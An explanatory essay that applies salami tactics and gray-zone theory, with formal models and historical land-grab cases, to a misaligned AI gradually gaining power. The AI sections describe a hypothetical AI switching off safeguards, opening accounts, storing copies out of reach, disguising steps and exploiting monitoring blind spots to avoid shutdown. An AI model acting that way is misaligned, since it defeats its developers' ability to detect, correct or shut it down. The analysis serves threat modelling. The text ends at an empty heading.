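# Gray-zone strategy as a model for gradual power accumulation by misaligned AI

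## What salami tactics and the gray zone are, and how they are applied to AI

Salami tactics are repeated small gains at a rival's expense, each too limited to provoke major retaliation. Strategists use the term mainly for states that expand while avoiding a major war, such as China when it built artificial islands on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, or Russia when it detached territory from Georgia and Ukraine. The gray zone is a newer and broader term for hostile competition that stays below the level treated as war or armed attack. AI researchers worry that an AI system with unintended goals could gain power over people, and they have often pictured this as a sudden seizure. The system might instead gain power gradually, as some states gain territory, through steps that each seem too small to fight over.

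### From Budapest to Schelling

The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungarian politics. Mátyás Rákosi led the Hungarian Communist Party, which won 17 percent of the vote in 1945 and held power alone a few years later. In *How we took over Hungary*, a speech to party members, Rákosi (1952) described how the Communists had pressed the much larger Smallholders' Party to expel its own deputies and members, one group after another. The English text calls this work "Salami Tactics". The speech also describes how the Communists made modest claims at first, so that opponents would not unite against them, and raised those claims later. *Time* reported Rákosi's account to American readers in *Hungary: Salami Tactics* (1952), but used the term for this second practice, "demanding a little more each day", which is the meaning that survived.

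Rákosi may not have coined the phrase. Popik's *Salami Tactics*, a web page on the expression's history, reproduces a dictionary citation from June 1947, when people in Budapest were already joking that Rákosi had "eaten the last of the salami". In another translation of the speech, in *Salami and Reparations*, Rákosi recalls what the method "was called" in those days, which sounds more like he was repeating an expression already in use than claiming it as his own.

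Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, brought the term into international relations with his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the chapter "The Art of Commitment," he joked that a child must have invented the tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet submerged. Then the child stands up, which puts no more of the child in the water than before, and wades a little, back and forth. Before long the parents are shouting at the child not to swim out of sight. The child never plainly broke the rule, because the rule didn't define "in."

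Schelling thought that states' promises and threats share this weakness. A commitment does not operate below some response threshold, the size or kind of action at which a defender acts forcefully, and usually nobody knows quite where that threshold lies. A rival can begin beneath it with a small trespass. If the defender objects, the rival calls the trespass an accident. If nobody objects, the rival continues, and the unopposed trespass becomes a precedent that raises the threshold for next time. Schelling did not think the method foolproof. The Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that American tolerance had a limit, and reached that limit in the missile crisis of 1962.

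### Four features

Writers used the phrase loosely for decades afterwards. In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Maass (2021) defined it by four features: rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope and potential repetition.

Maass uses "rivalry" to mean sustained competition between the same actors in some arena, where each counts the other's gain as its own loss. Minor acts matter in a rivalry because they may lead to others. The definition excludes isolated episodes of expansion, such as China's reabsorption of Hong Kong.

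A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, which it must then accept or try to reverse. A threat comes before any change, so the state that receives it can refuse and wait to see whether it was serious. Once a new fence, patrol route or garrison is in place, the defender has lost that option and must be the one to escalate if it wants to reverse the change. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson, 2016) classifies faits accomplis by whether they are gradual or decisive and by whether they involve coercion. Salami tactics are the gradual kind, while Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956 was decisive and, in Jackson's view, not coercive.

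Limited scope means that each slice, or small gain, harms the defender less than taking it back would. Maass derives this condition from a formal model of the defender's choice. The tactic fails if the expander misjudges how much the defender values the slice.

For the last feature, repetition, Maass requires only the prospect of further slices. Salami tactics are a policy, not an outcome, so a campaign that a defender stops after one slice still counts. The expander doesn't need a plan drawn up in advance either. Broad ambitions and alertness to openings are enough, as each success creates the next opportunity. This matters for AI because evidence of a long-range plan may be hard to find.

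### The gray zone and its critics

The term "gray zone" became fashionable in American defense circles around 2015, after Russia seized Crimea and while China was building islands. Mazarr gave the fullest early definition in *Mastering the Gray Zone* (2015), a monograph for the US Army War College. He defined gray zone conflict as the pursuit of political objectives through integrated campaigns that mostly use nonmilitary tools. These campaigns try to stay below the thresholds that would trigger conventional war, and they move gradually toward their objectives without seeking a conclusive result by a set date. Mazarr called them "classic 'salami-slicing' strategies" in one important sense, reinforced with tools that range from cyberattacks to energy diplomacy and fleets of fishing vessels.

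The two terms overlap but are not interchangeable. "Salami tactics" refers to how gains accumulate, while "gray zone" refers to the level of hostility at which a contest takes place. A propaganda campaign, for example, can be a gray-zone activity without producing any lasting gain for the side that runs it.

Critics soon complained that the newer term meant too much. *50 Shades of Gray* (Elkus, 2015) criticized a definition from a former head of US Special Operations Command, which described gray wars as those whose participants minimize the scope and scale of combat. People were applying the term both to Russia's deniable soldiers in Ukraine and to the wars in Syria and Iraq, where factions fought openly for their survival. Elkus also found little new in the concept, because strategists already had proxy warfare, salami-slicing and compellence (Schelling's word for forcing an opponent to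 act, as opposed to deterring it), along with a large body of neglected Cold War research. Mazarr defended the concept, and *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (Elkus, 2015), published two weeks after the first article, repeated the charge that the concept was hopelessly muddled.

Hal Brands, a historian of American strategy, took a middle position. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), he granted that enthusiasts had stretched the idea until it was useless, citing an analysis that put China's maritime expansion in the same category as the Islamic State's reign of terror. He proposed narrowing the concept to coercion that is deliberately kept below open war, usually incremental and to some degree disguised, so that analysts can say what falls outside it. Maass remained doubtful and judged such umbrella categories poorly suited to precise policy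 guidance. The dispute continues, and an article from NDU Press (2024), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that the concept must explain how gray zone activity leads to success or failure and when it becomes something else.

The critics have the stronger argument on policy, and their complaint would apply even more to AI. Almost any unwanted behavior by an AI system falls short of catastrophe, so a "gray zone" of AI misconduct would include nearly everything from a wrong answer to a stolen password. Maass's four features can at least be used to rule out cases that don't fit. The gray zone concept is still useful for its central observation that an actor who knows a defender's threshold can deliberately stay below it.

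Cyber strategists took up the idea because they face a similar problem. A single intrusion into a network rarely decides a conflict. The intruder copies some designs or disrupts a service for a day, and a government that replied with missiles would look reckless. Persistent engagement is an American doctrine of contesting intrusions continuously instead of waiting for one large enough to punish. Its theorists argue that a campaign of intrusions can shift the balance of power between states even if no single operation does. An argument that an AI could gain control by small steps needs a similar claim that the steps add up.

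### Misaligned AI and the uses of power

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, such as getting a high score on some measure or completing a task whatever the consequences. Such a system may seek power even if power is not its goal, because power helps with many other goals. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which compiles risks from earlier research, lists money, energy and other resources among the things that would often help an AI achieve its objectives. *AI Deception* (2023) points out that a system will probably do better at whatever it is trying to do if it keeps running. The survey also distinguishes soft power over people, which works through appeal and persuasion, from hard power, which works through coercion, and notes that deception serves both.

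*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers two reasons why an AI's gain in power would be a human loss. First, many types of power, including military power, are zero-sum, so one side can have more only if another has less. Second, people would be likely to use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned system, which gives that system a reason to weaken them. The second reason matters more here because it supplies the rivalry that Maass's definition requires. Both reasons concern what would be useful to an AI, but whether a particular system would act on them depends on its goals, how well it plans and what it risks if people notice.

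Much of the literature on AI takeover focuses on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete domination of all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term to this literature. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala describes the usual scenario, in which a superintelligent AI cooperates until it can achieve such an advantage and only then turns on its makers. Sotala explains that an AI might act sooner if, for instance, a competing AI might strike first or if it sought only more autonomy. Writers on geopolitics now apply the term to countries too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. It adds that a state could not have this advantage while its rivals could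 still retaliate with disastrous effect.

A misaligned AI could wait until it has overwhelming strength, gamble on an early bid for power, or use salami tactics. With salami tactics, it would take what it could at each stage without provoking a serious response, and each gain would make the next one easier or safer. The campaign succeeds only if a last slice turns the accumulated gains into control that the defender can no longer undo.

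### Fitting the parts together

Moving the model from states to AI means finding a counterpart for each part.

| Part | Between states | With a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expander | A state dissatisfied with its position | One AI system, or many copies working toward the same end |
| Defender | A rival state and its allies | The developer, the state and the public |
| Territory | Land, sea, spheres of influence | Permissions, computing power, money, information, influence over decisions |
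| Fait accompli | A new outpost or patrol route | A safeguard switched off, an account opened, a copy stored out of reach |
| Response threshold | The act that would bring serious retaliation | The act that would lead people to restrict, retrain or shut down the system |

In the AI case, the defender is three parties with different thresholds for responding. A developer sees the most and can act fastest, but it also earns money from the system. A government can compel a shutdown but may learn of a problem late. Members of the public can do little beyond refusing a product or pressing a government to act. As a result, one party may never notice a step that would alarm another. State alliances have the same problem, though allies at least tend to agree on who the adversary is.

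The idea of rivalry fits AI less well. Vietnam and the Philippines know that China wants the disputed waters, but a company that deploys an AI system regards it as a product and may not know that it is in a contest. This probably helps a misaligned AI, since Maass finds that salami tactics appeal most when the defender has little fear of further losses. But it also means that finding a single incriminating log could suddenly turn the contest into an open rivalry.

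Cases where people consent are even harder to classify. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments voluntarily hand over functions to AI systems, because the systems are profitable and good at the work, until the systems make all the decisions. People lose control gradually, but nobody has imposed anything on them, so it isn't a fait accompli by Maass's definition. If an AI obtained the same functions by misrepresenting its abilities or aims, the consent would count for much less and the case would be closer to salami tactics. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through incremental AI adoption without any coordinated plan by AIs, is a voluntary case.

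Few if any published works apply salami tactics or the gray zone to misaligned AI by name, so the application has to be assembled mostly from separate literatures on strategy and AI. In the strategic literature, Mazarr set nonstate actors aside because their use of gradual methods might have distinct features. In the AI literature, the nearest parallel is a footnote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally. The footnote describes a hypothetical misaligned system that reshapes decisions and flows of information through thousands of tiny simultaneous adjustments, which observers might miss because the results look natural and beneficial. It leaves out the defender's choice about whether to respond, which is central to the strategic theory.

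The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a different tool from security studies. It proposes watching for loss of control with the warning methods that intelligence agencies use. The institute's newsletter introduced an interview with the report's authors, *Q&A* (2026), by comparing loss of control to bankruptcy in Hemingway, which comes "Gradually, and then suddenly." But control could be lost gradually without an AI choosing its steps to stay under a threshold, so agreeing that the loss would be gradual doesn't settle whether an AI would use that strategy.

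How far the comparison holds depends on two questions. The first is whether small advantages can add up to control. Mazarr suspected that gray zone campaigns can avoid a meaningful response or achieve significant and timely results, but have difficulty doing both. If the same is true of an AI, a cautious system might collect minor privileges for years without coming close to control. The second question is whether an AI's patience and freedom from politics change the calculation. An AI has no voters or generals to satisfy and seemingly no need for results by a particular date, so slow results would be less of a problem for it. But its developer may replace it within months, and a system that expects to be replaced has less reason to wait.

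## Why a defender lets each small step pass

Small gains can add up to control only if the defender leaves most of them in place. A defender may do better by accepting a loss even when it is stronger than the expander and knows exactly what it has lost. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass uses a two-stage game to work out when this happens.

### The two-stage game

The expander moves first and can either leave the status quo alone or carry out a fait accompli. If it acts, the defender ends the game by accepting the change or retaliating, with anything from sanctions to war. Retaliation may fail to undo the change.

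| Symbol | Meaning in Maass's game | Possible counterpart with a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost to the expander of carrying out the step | Effort and computing time diverted from assigned work |
| i | Influence that passes from defender to expander | A permission, an account, access to data |
| xS | Further gains the expander expects to follow | Later steps that the new access makes possible |
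| xR | Further losses the defender expects to follow | Later harm that people expect if they let the step stand |
| r | Cost to the defender of retaliating | Lost revenue, interrupted service, staff time |
| v | Probability that retaliation reverses the step | Chance of finding and closing every account or copy |
| u | Punishment that retaliation inflicts on the expander | Restriction, retraining or shutdown |
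| p | Probability that the defender accepts the step | Chance that people let the step stand |

S and R stand for "state" and "rival", Maass's names for the two players. Q is the value of the status quo to each side. It appears in every outcome, so it cancels out.

A defender that accepts the step loses i + xR. A defender that retaliates pays r for certain, and still loses i + xR if the attempt at reversal fails, which happens with probability 1 − v. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

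r > v(i + xR).

The right-hand side is the loss that the defender can expect to avoid by retaliating. An expander that foresees acceptance will gain i + xS at a cost of c, so it moves when

i + xS > c.

Suppose the slice is worth 2 and the defender expects to lose another 3 to later steps (xR = 3). Retaliating means a loss of 3 for the defender and has a 40 percent chance of success. It would save the defender 0.4 × (2 + 3) = 2 on average, which is less than the 3 it would lose, so the defender yields. Now suppose the defender fears later steps more, so that xR rises to 8 while the slice and everything else stay the same. Retaliating would then save 0.4 × (2 + 8) = 4 on average, which is more than 3, so the defender retaliates.

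### Five favorable conditions

The two inequalities yield the five conditions under which Maass expects salami tactics to appeal most. The defender is more likely to accept a step when retaliation would be burdensome (high r), when reversal is unlikely (low v) and when it has little fear of further losses (low xR). The expander has more reason to act when the step takes few resources (low c) and when it expects further gains (high xS). Expanders can influence most of these quantities. They threaten to strike back, build things that are hard to remove, use sympathetic locals who require few resources, and describe each step as lawful and limited.

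The size of the slice is not on the list because it works in both directions. A larger slice is better worth taking and also better worth taking back. Rearranging the inequalities gives the range of slices that an expander would want and a defender would tolerate:

c − xS < i < r/v − xR.

In the example, the upper limit is 3/0.4 − 3 = 4.5. Once xR reaches 8, the limit falls below zero, so the defender would respond even to a step worthless in itself, because of the steps it expected to follow.

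Maass also combines the two inequalities into one, r > v(c + xR − xS). The combined inequality follows from the other two because an expander moves only if i is greater than c − xS, but it cannot replace them. With xR still at 8, c = 1 and xS = 4, the right-hand side is 0.4 × (1 + 8 − 4) = 2, which is less than 3, so the combined inequality holds. Yet the defender retaliates against a slice of 2, as before. The combined inequality correctly shows the direction of each of the five conditions' effects, but it omits i, so it cannot show whether a particular step will go unanswered.

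### Moving despite expected punishment

Maass's second scenario covers an expander that expects retaliation and moves anyway. It pays both c and u, and keeps its gains only if reversal fails, so it moves when

(1 − v)(i + xS) > c + u.

With the numbers above, the left-hand side is 0.6 × (2 + 4) = 3.6. Subtracting 1 for the step itself leaves 2.6, so the expander will accept any punishment below that. Raising the chance of reversal from 40 to 70 percent would lower that limit to 0.8. Maass interprets Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea as a case where sanctions were likely but reversal was not.

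Often the expander doesn't know which response it will get. Maass's general condition for moving covers this case:

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + xS) > c + (1 − p)u.

With a punishment of 4, the expander would end up 1.4 worse off if the defender were certain to retaliate and 5 better off if the defender accepted the move. Moving is worthwhile on average if the chance of acceptance is above about 22 percent. The expander estimates all these quantities itself, including the defender's fear.

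Punishing an AI may work differently from reversing what it did. Retraining or shutdown punishes the AI only if its goals make that a loss, and developers may not know whether they do. Reversing a step takes away what the AI gained from it, regardless of how the AI values its own future.

The game also leaves out deterrence, a common reason for retaliating. Real defenders sometimes punish a step they cannot undo in order to discourage the next attempt. In the game, punishment hurts the expander but brings the defender no benefit of its own, so a defender with no chance of reversing a step accepts the step, however little it would lose by retaliating.

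### The burden of acting first

The value of r is high partly because a fait accompli changes who has to act. Schelling explained this with the legal doctrine of "last clear chance," which holds a party responsible for a collision when only that party could still have prevented it. A strategist tries to leave the last clear chance to the other side. Schelling repeats a story in which someone reminds Khrushchev that Berlin is not worth a war to him either, and he replies, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

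Undoing a step is also harder than preventing one. To deter an expander, a defender can leave a threat in place indefinitely and need only demand that the expander stop. To make the expander withdraw, the defender must take the first action, set a deadline and specify how far back is far enough. Similarly, a company can more easily refuse an AI system access to its payment software than withdraw that access after a year, when several departments depend on it.

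Vague commitments make inaction even easier. The Western garrison in Berlin was tiny, but it occupied a sharply bounded area and could not retreat gracefully, so the commitment to defend that area was believable. The commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up, Western governments could interpret their obligations as not requiring force, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected them to. A defender that can read its own rule strictly or leniently will be tempted by the lenient reading, because the strict one obliges it to incur r.

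### Isolated incident or campaign

An expander that calls a trespass an accident, blames third parties or claims a special grievance is trying to keep xR low. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models why such explanations work. In its model, an attacker strikes one victim while a second looks on. The two can resist effectively together, but a victim who fights alone does worse than one who surrenders. The bystander would help if she knew she was next, and she stays out only because the attack may have nothing to do with her.

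Her decision depends on how likely she thinks she is to be attacked next. Suppose that she would lose 10 if conquered and 2 by fighting, and that the attacker would still defeat the pair 30 percent of the time. Her average loss from joining the fight is then 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 5, so she stays out unless she thinks her chance of being next is above one half. The first victim therefore expects no help and surrenders.

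In Che and colleagues' model, a higher cost of attack discourages aggression, but it also makes any attack that does occur look more like an exception, since the attacker must have had an unusual reason to accept that cost. In the simplest version, when the attacker expects the first victim to surrender, the chance that it also wants the second is (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the cost as a share of the largest possible prize. The bystander in the example would join the fight at a cost of 0.2, where that chance is 67 percent, but stay out at 0.5, where it is 33 percent. A high c can therefore reassure a bystander as well as deter an attacker, whereas in Maass's game it can only deter.

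Bystanders matter for AI because the defender is made up of several parties. A company that learns of misconduct by another company's system may blame that system's training or careless deployment, and conclude that its own system doesn't have the same problem. It may be right, and checking would take effort. The conclusion is weaker when both companies use the same underlying model, because a goal that came from training would then be present in both systems.

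### Not knowing who did it

The analysis so far assumes that the defender knows who took the step. If it doesn't, the expected penalty falls in proportion to the chance of identifying the culprit correctly. In the example with a punishment of 4, the expander needed only a 22 percent chance of escaping retaliation for the step to be worthwhile. If the defender retaliates whenever it identifies the culprit, and never otherwise, it must do so more than 78 percent of the time to deter the step.

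Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, found that imperfect attribution does more than reduce the expected penalty for an attack. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only a noisy signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The defender can miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and engineering errors for the damage the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges. It can blame the wrong party, as the Pentagon did in 1998 when it attributed intrusions by three teenagers to Iraq. Or it can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it mistook a security test for Russian hacking.

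Each attacker in the model weighs its gain from attacking against how much attacking would raise its chance of being punished. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. Baliga and colleagues cite as an example Russia's use of North Korean internet addresses in its cyberattack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. An AI's misconduct could similarly be mistaken for the work of human intruders, or for the ordinary bugs and user errors that make up most of what a security team investigates.

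Better evidence can sometimes weaken deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence because each remaining alarm is more credible. But suppose investigators discover a telltale piece of code that appears in only some of an attacker's intrusions. When they don't find it, they become less sure that the attacker is guilty and less willing to retaliate. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, this raises the probability of attack from one quarter to one third. A developer that learned to recognize one clear sign of deliberate misconduct could make the same mistake by treating every incident without that sign as innocent.

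When an AI agent causes harm on the open internet, the victim can see what it did but not which company's model, which session or which account was behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic, and the connection emerged only when two separate investigations converged. Human attackers are hard to trace in the same way, but AI agents add a second problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalties can influence an AI's own conduct only if people can identify the AI itself as well as the person or company responsible, and identifying the AI is harder. In Maass's terms, a fine on the operator may not raise u for the system that took the step.

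Concealing a step may protect it more than keeping it small does. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a survey experiment on hypothetical attacks, found that late discovery and doubtful attribution reduced public support for retaliation, whether the attack was digital or physical. The scale of the attack mattered much less. Governments and companies do not simply follow public opinion, but the result is evidence against the view that small steps go unanswered only because they are small.

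### When waiting is sensible

A defender may also let a step pass in order to learn more. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) models a challenger that makes a small probing attack and may follow it with a larger one. Some challengers want only the first prize, and a defender that waits will often find that such a challenger stops without being punished. The paper's example is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met little response, and did not attack the Greek part of the island or Greece in the next 49 years. A defender firmly committed to punishing the larger attack can overlook the smaller one, so restraint is a sign of strength in this version of the model. In another version, strong defenders punish the probe to show their strength, while weak ones let it pass and then suffer the larger attack.

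The case for waiting assumes that the second attack will be larger than the first, so the defender knows when to stop waiting, and that punishing late is no harder than punishing early. Salami tactics undermine both assumptions, because an expander that keeps every slice small never makes the large attack, and its accumulated gains may make later punishment harder. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considered a defender that is growing weaker and does not know how much a rising rival wants. The defender prefers to make concessions if the rival's aims are limited and to fight early if they are unlimited. How long it should wait depends on whether it learns about the rival's aims faster than it loses the ability to resist them.

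A defender may also let a step pass because its resources are limited. Treisman (2004) showed in *Rational Appeasement* that a state with many challengers may have to concede in one place to keep enough strength to deter challengers elsewhere. Developers face an extreme form of this problem because a widely used AI system takes far more actions than any staff could investigate.

### Learning from the pattern

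Maass's game has a single round and represents whatever happens later with fixed estimates, xS and xR, whereas James Fearon's bargaining model derives those later results from many rounds of play. The simplest way to represent a campaign in Maass's terms is to repeat the game and let each step change the numbers.

Suppose that the defender would lose another 30 in a full campaign, and that after the first step it sees a 10 percent chance that one is under way. Then xR is 3, and the defender in the original example yields. Suppose also that each new incident is twice as likely with a campaign as without one. After the second step, the defender's estimate rises to 18 percent and xR to about 5.5. Retaliating would now prevent a loss of 2.98 but cause a loss of 3, so the defender yields again. After the third step, the estimate is 31 percent and retaliating would prevent a loss of about 4.5,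 so the defender responds. If the expander disguises its steps so that each is only 1.1 times as likely with a campaign, the same defender does not respond until the ninth step.

Each step gives the defender more evidence, but it may also make retaliation more damaging to the defender or reversal less likely. In the example, the third step would still go unanswered if the first two had raised r from 3 to more than 4.5. Maass warns that frequent or brazen steps make an expander look like a rival with unlimited aims, one worth great sacrifices to defeat. Slowing down helps the expander only if it leads the defender to forget or explain away what it has seen. Software logs preserve the evidence, but someone still has to connect the entries.

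### How risk accumulates

Even a defender that learns nothing may respond to some steps unpredictably. Schelling thought that a country could benefit from a reputation for occasionally being unreasonable, and compared this to placing a few booby traps at random. For an expander, a small risk at each step becomes a large one over a long campaign. If each step independently carries a 2 percent chance of a forceful response, the chance of at least one such response in 100 steps is

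1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The chance passes 50 percent at the 35th step. To keep the risk for the whole campaign below 10 percent, the expander would need to reduce the risk per step to about one in a thousand.

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. An expander's risk may be 2 percent on average because it doesn't know what kind of defender it faces, and in that case the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

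| Source of the 2 percent average risk | Chance of at least one forceful response in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Every defender responds to 2 percent of steps, independently | 87% |
| Half of defenders never respond; half respond to 4 percent of steps | 49% |
| Nine in ten never respond; one in ten responds to 20 percent of steps | 10% |
| Ninety-eight in a hundred never respond; two respond to every step | 2% |

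This kind of correlation favors the expander, which also learns about the defender as it goes. In the third row, an expander that has taken twenty steps without a response can be almost certain that the defender is passive. Growing suspicion in the defender has the opposite effect. If it doubles the risk per step from 2 to 4 percent after the fiftieth step, the total risk rises to about 95 percent.

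An AI's steps would probably be strongly correlated in whether they are detected. If one monitoring program reviews everything a system does, a blind spot in that program hides every step of the same type. But a single discovery could lead investigators to check old logs and every copy of the model, exposing steps they had missed. The correlation would then make a forceful response less likely, but much more damaging to the AI if it came.

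The damage matters because an expander has more to lose as its gains grow. A state that meets resistance may lose only its latest slice, and may learn something useful about its rival. An AI that people shut down or retrain could lose everything. Suppose all slices are of equal value, each step carries an independent 2 percent risk of a forceful response, and any such response takes away everything gained so far. Once the expander holds more than 49 slices, the expected loss from one more step exceeds the expected gain. An expander that cared only about its expected holdings would stop there, unless it expected a later slice to be worth far more than the others.

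## What states have gained and lost by small steps

How long an expanding state can safely continue depends on how often defenders respond with force. The fullest historical record comes from the political scientist Dan Altman, who catalogued states' attempts to take territory from one another since 1918.

### Counting land grabs

*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) explains the main categories with the example of an armed robber and a man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. Or he can snatch it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

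The coding rules rely on what outsiders can observe. An attempt to conquer an entire state counts as brute force, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Territory ceded under threat counts as coercion, as when Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938. An attempt to seize a small part of a state, which Altman calls a land grab, counts as a fait accompli, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the standard example. Because researchers can rarely document an intention to avoid war, the rules use the size of the target as a proxy for it.

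Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to cede territory. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, a National Interest article about the study, gives the figures since 1945, and the earlier ones can be found by subtracting these from the totals.

| Period | Land grabs that took territory | Cessions under public threat | Ratio |
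|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 | 41 to 1 |
| Whole period | 112 | 13 | 8.6 to 1 |

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass cites Altman for a ratio of roughly nine to one. The number is right, but Maass could mislead readers by presenting it as a difference in how likely each method is to gain a state territory. The ratio compares how many gains each method produced, and a method can produce more gains simply because states try it more often. The ratio also depends on what counts as a case. In 28 of the 112 land grabs, the victim was trying to take back what it had just lost. Without those, the ratio is 84 to 13, or about 6.5 to 1. Counting territory that states gave up under private pressure would lower it further.

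The way states take territory also changed greatly after 1945, which the overall ratio doesn't show. Land grabs came at about 1.1 a year both before and after 1945, so the National Interest's statement that they are on the rise doesn't fit the counts it quotes. But states almost stopped obtaining territory by public threats and largely stopped trying to conquer whole countries. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas 2022), a US Army officer's analysis that draws on Altman's research, gives four attempts to conquer whole countries since 1945, compared with 65 limited seizures. (The second figure is lower than Altman's 82, possibly because it leaves out some of the retaliatory grabs.) Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, the book also finds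 that large conquests have waned while small seizures have persisted.

### How often defenders fought back

Most land grabs did not start wars. In 56 of the 84 distinct cases, or two-thirds, the victim did not immediately try to retake the territory. This supports the view that states often keep limited gains, although some of these victims may have recovered the territory years later.

Altman found 28 distinct seizures of islands in the century after 1918, and only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. One war in 28 seizures is a rate of 3.6 percent. If that were the true risk and each seizure were independent, a state that seized twenty islands would have about an even chance of causing at least one war. But a single war is very little evidence, and the record is statistically compatible with a risk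 anywhere from well under 1 percent to 18 percent.

That one war went badly for Argentina, which started it. Its military rulers expected Britain to accept the loss of some remote islands, but Britain sent a fleet and recaptured them within three months, and the junta collapsed. Even a state that expands by small steps can therefore lose far more than its latest gain. Pakistan made a similar misjudgment in 1999, when its troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought to recover them. By Altman's count in 2018, nuclear powers had fought each other only twice, at Kargil and in a 1969 clash between China and the Soviet Union over a river island.

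Each seizure carries a low risk of war, but seizures are now the usual form of conquest, so they can still start a large share of the world's wars. *Taking Territory* attributes many wars since 1945 to faits accomplis in which the expander miscalculated. Colas reports from Altman's research that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail. In terms of Maass's game, the chance of reversal, v, starts fairly high and falls as the expander digs in.

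### Florida, 1810 to 1819

Maass's older case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to West Florida to encourage residents to break with Spain. Rebels captured the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the surrounding district. In April 1813 American forces took Mobile, whose garrison surrendered without a fight.

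East Florida was harder to take. A second agent, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized Amelia Island in March 1812. Britain protested and Madison disavowed them, but he quietly told Georgia's governor not to make them give the land back. Spain still recovered the island, then lost it to a different band of adventurers in 1817. President James Monroe sent troops to expel them and cited the disorder as proof that Spain no longer had any authority there. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than 1,000 men, officially to fight the Seminoles, and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine.

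Spain protested and looked for allies, but the European powers agreed that year to deny it military aid, and Spain then negotiated. Under the treaty of 1819, the United States received all of Florida, agreed to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain, and gave up its claim to Texas. It annexed Texas a generation later, when Spain no longer held it.

Maass calls this a textbook case, and the sequence of small, deniable steps fits his definition closely. But two features make it weaker evidence that small gains add up. First, Spain ceded the rest of Florida through negotiation, after Secretary of State John Quincy Adams warned that it might soon have no Florida left to give. By Altman's rules, that looks more like coercion than a fait accompli. Second, Spain was too weak to resist mainly because of events elsewhere. It had just come through a civil war, and rebels were winning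 in Buenos Aires, Venezuela and Chile. Gaining Baton Rouge and Mobile helped the Americans take the rest of Florida, but did little to cause the collapse that made Spain give in.

### Georgia and Crimea, 2008 to 2014

Russia prepared its gains in Georgia for years by paying much of the budget of South Ossetia's separatist government and giving residents Russian passports. In August 2008, after separatist attacks, Georgia's president ordered an assault on the region. Russia invaded, saying it was protecting its peacekeepers and citizens. Georgia fought back, but within five days it had lost South Ossetia and Abkhazia, nearly a fifth of its territory. The United States, which Maass treats as the rival Russia needed to keep out, flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid. Russian troops later extended the border fences a little at a time, at night.

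Crimea followed in February 2014, after protesters in Kyiv drove out President Viktor Yanukovych, in whom Moscow had invested heavily. Soldiers without insignia set up checkpoints between the peninsula and the mainland, then took the parliament, the airports and the military bases. Ukraine's interim government told its forces not to resist. Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy and, according to Colas, suffered one casualty. Russia also incited a separatist war in Donetsk and Luhansk.

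This time the West retaliated, though not with force. The other members of the G8 suspended Russia, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in stages. Russia's prime minister estimated at the end of 2015 that sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion. Maass suspects that Putin had expected less economic damage, since oil prices had not yet fallen when Russia acted. But Russia secured its naval base at Sevastopol, Ukraine's progress toward NATO stopped, and Putin's approval rating rose by about 20 points.

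Russia kept the territory it took, including Crimea, which is about 4 percent of Ukraine's land, but it lost influence over the rest of the country. Ukraine's new government signed the agreement with the European Union that Yanukovych had refused, and most voters in Crimea, who had leaned toward Moscow, no longer took part in Ukraine's elections. Russia's attempt at a full-scale invasion in 2022 suggests that its earlier gains had not given it the control it wanted.

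### The South China Sea

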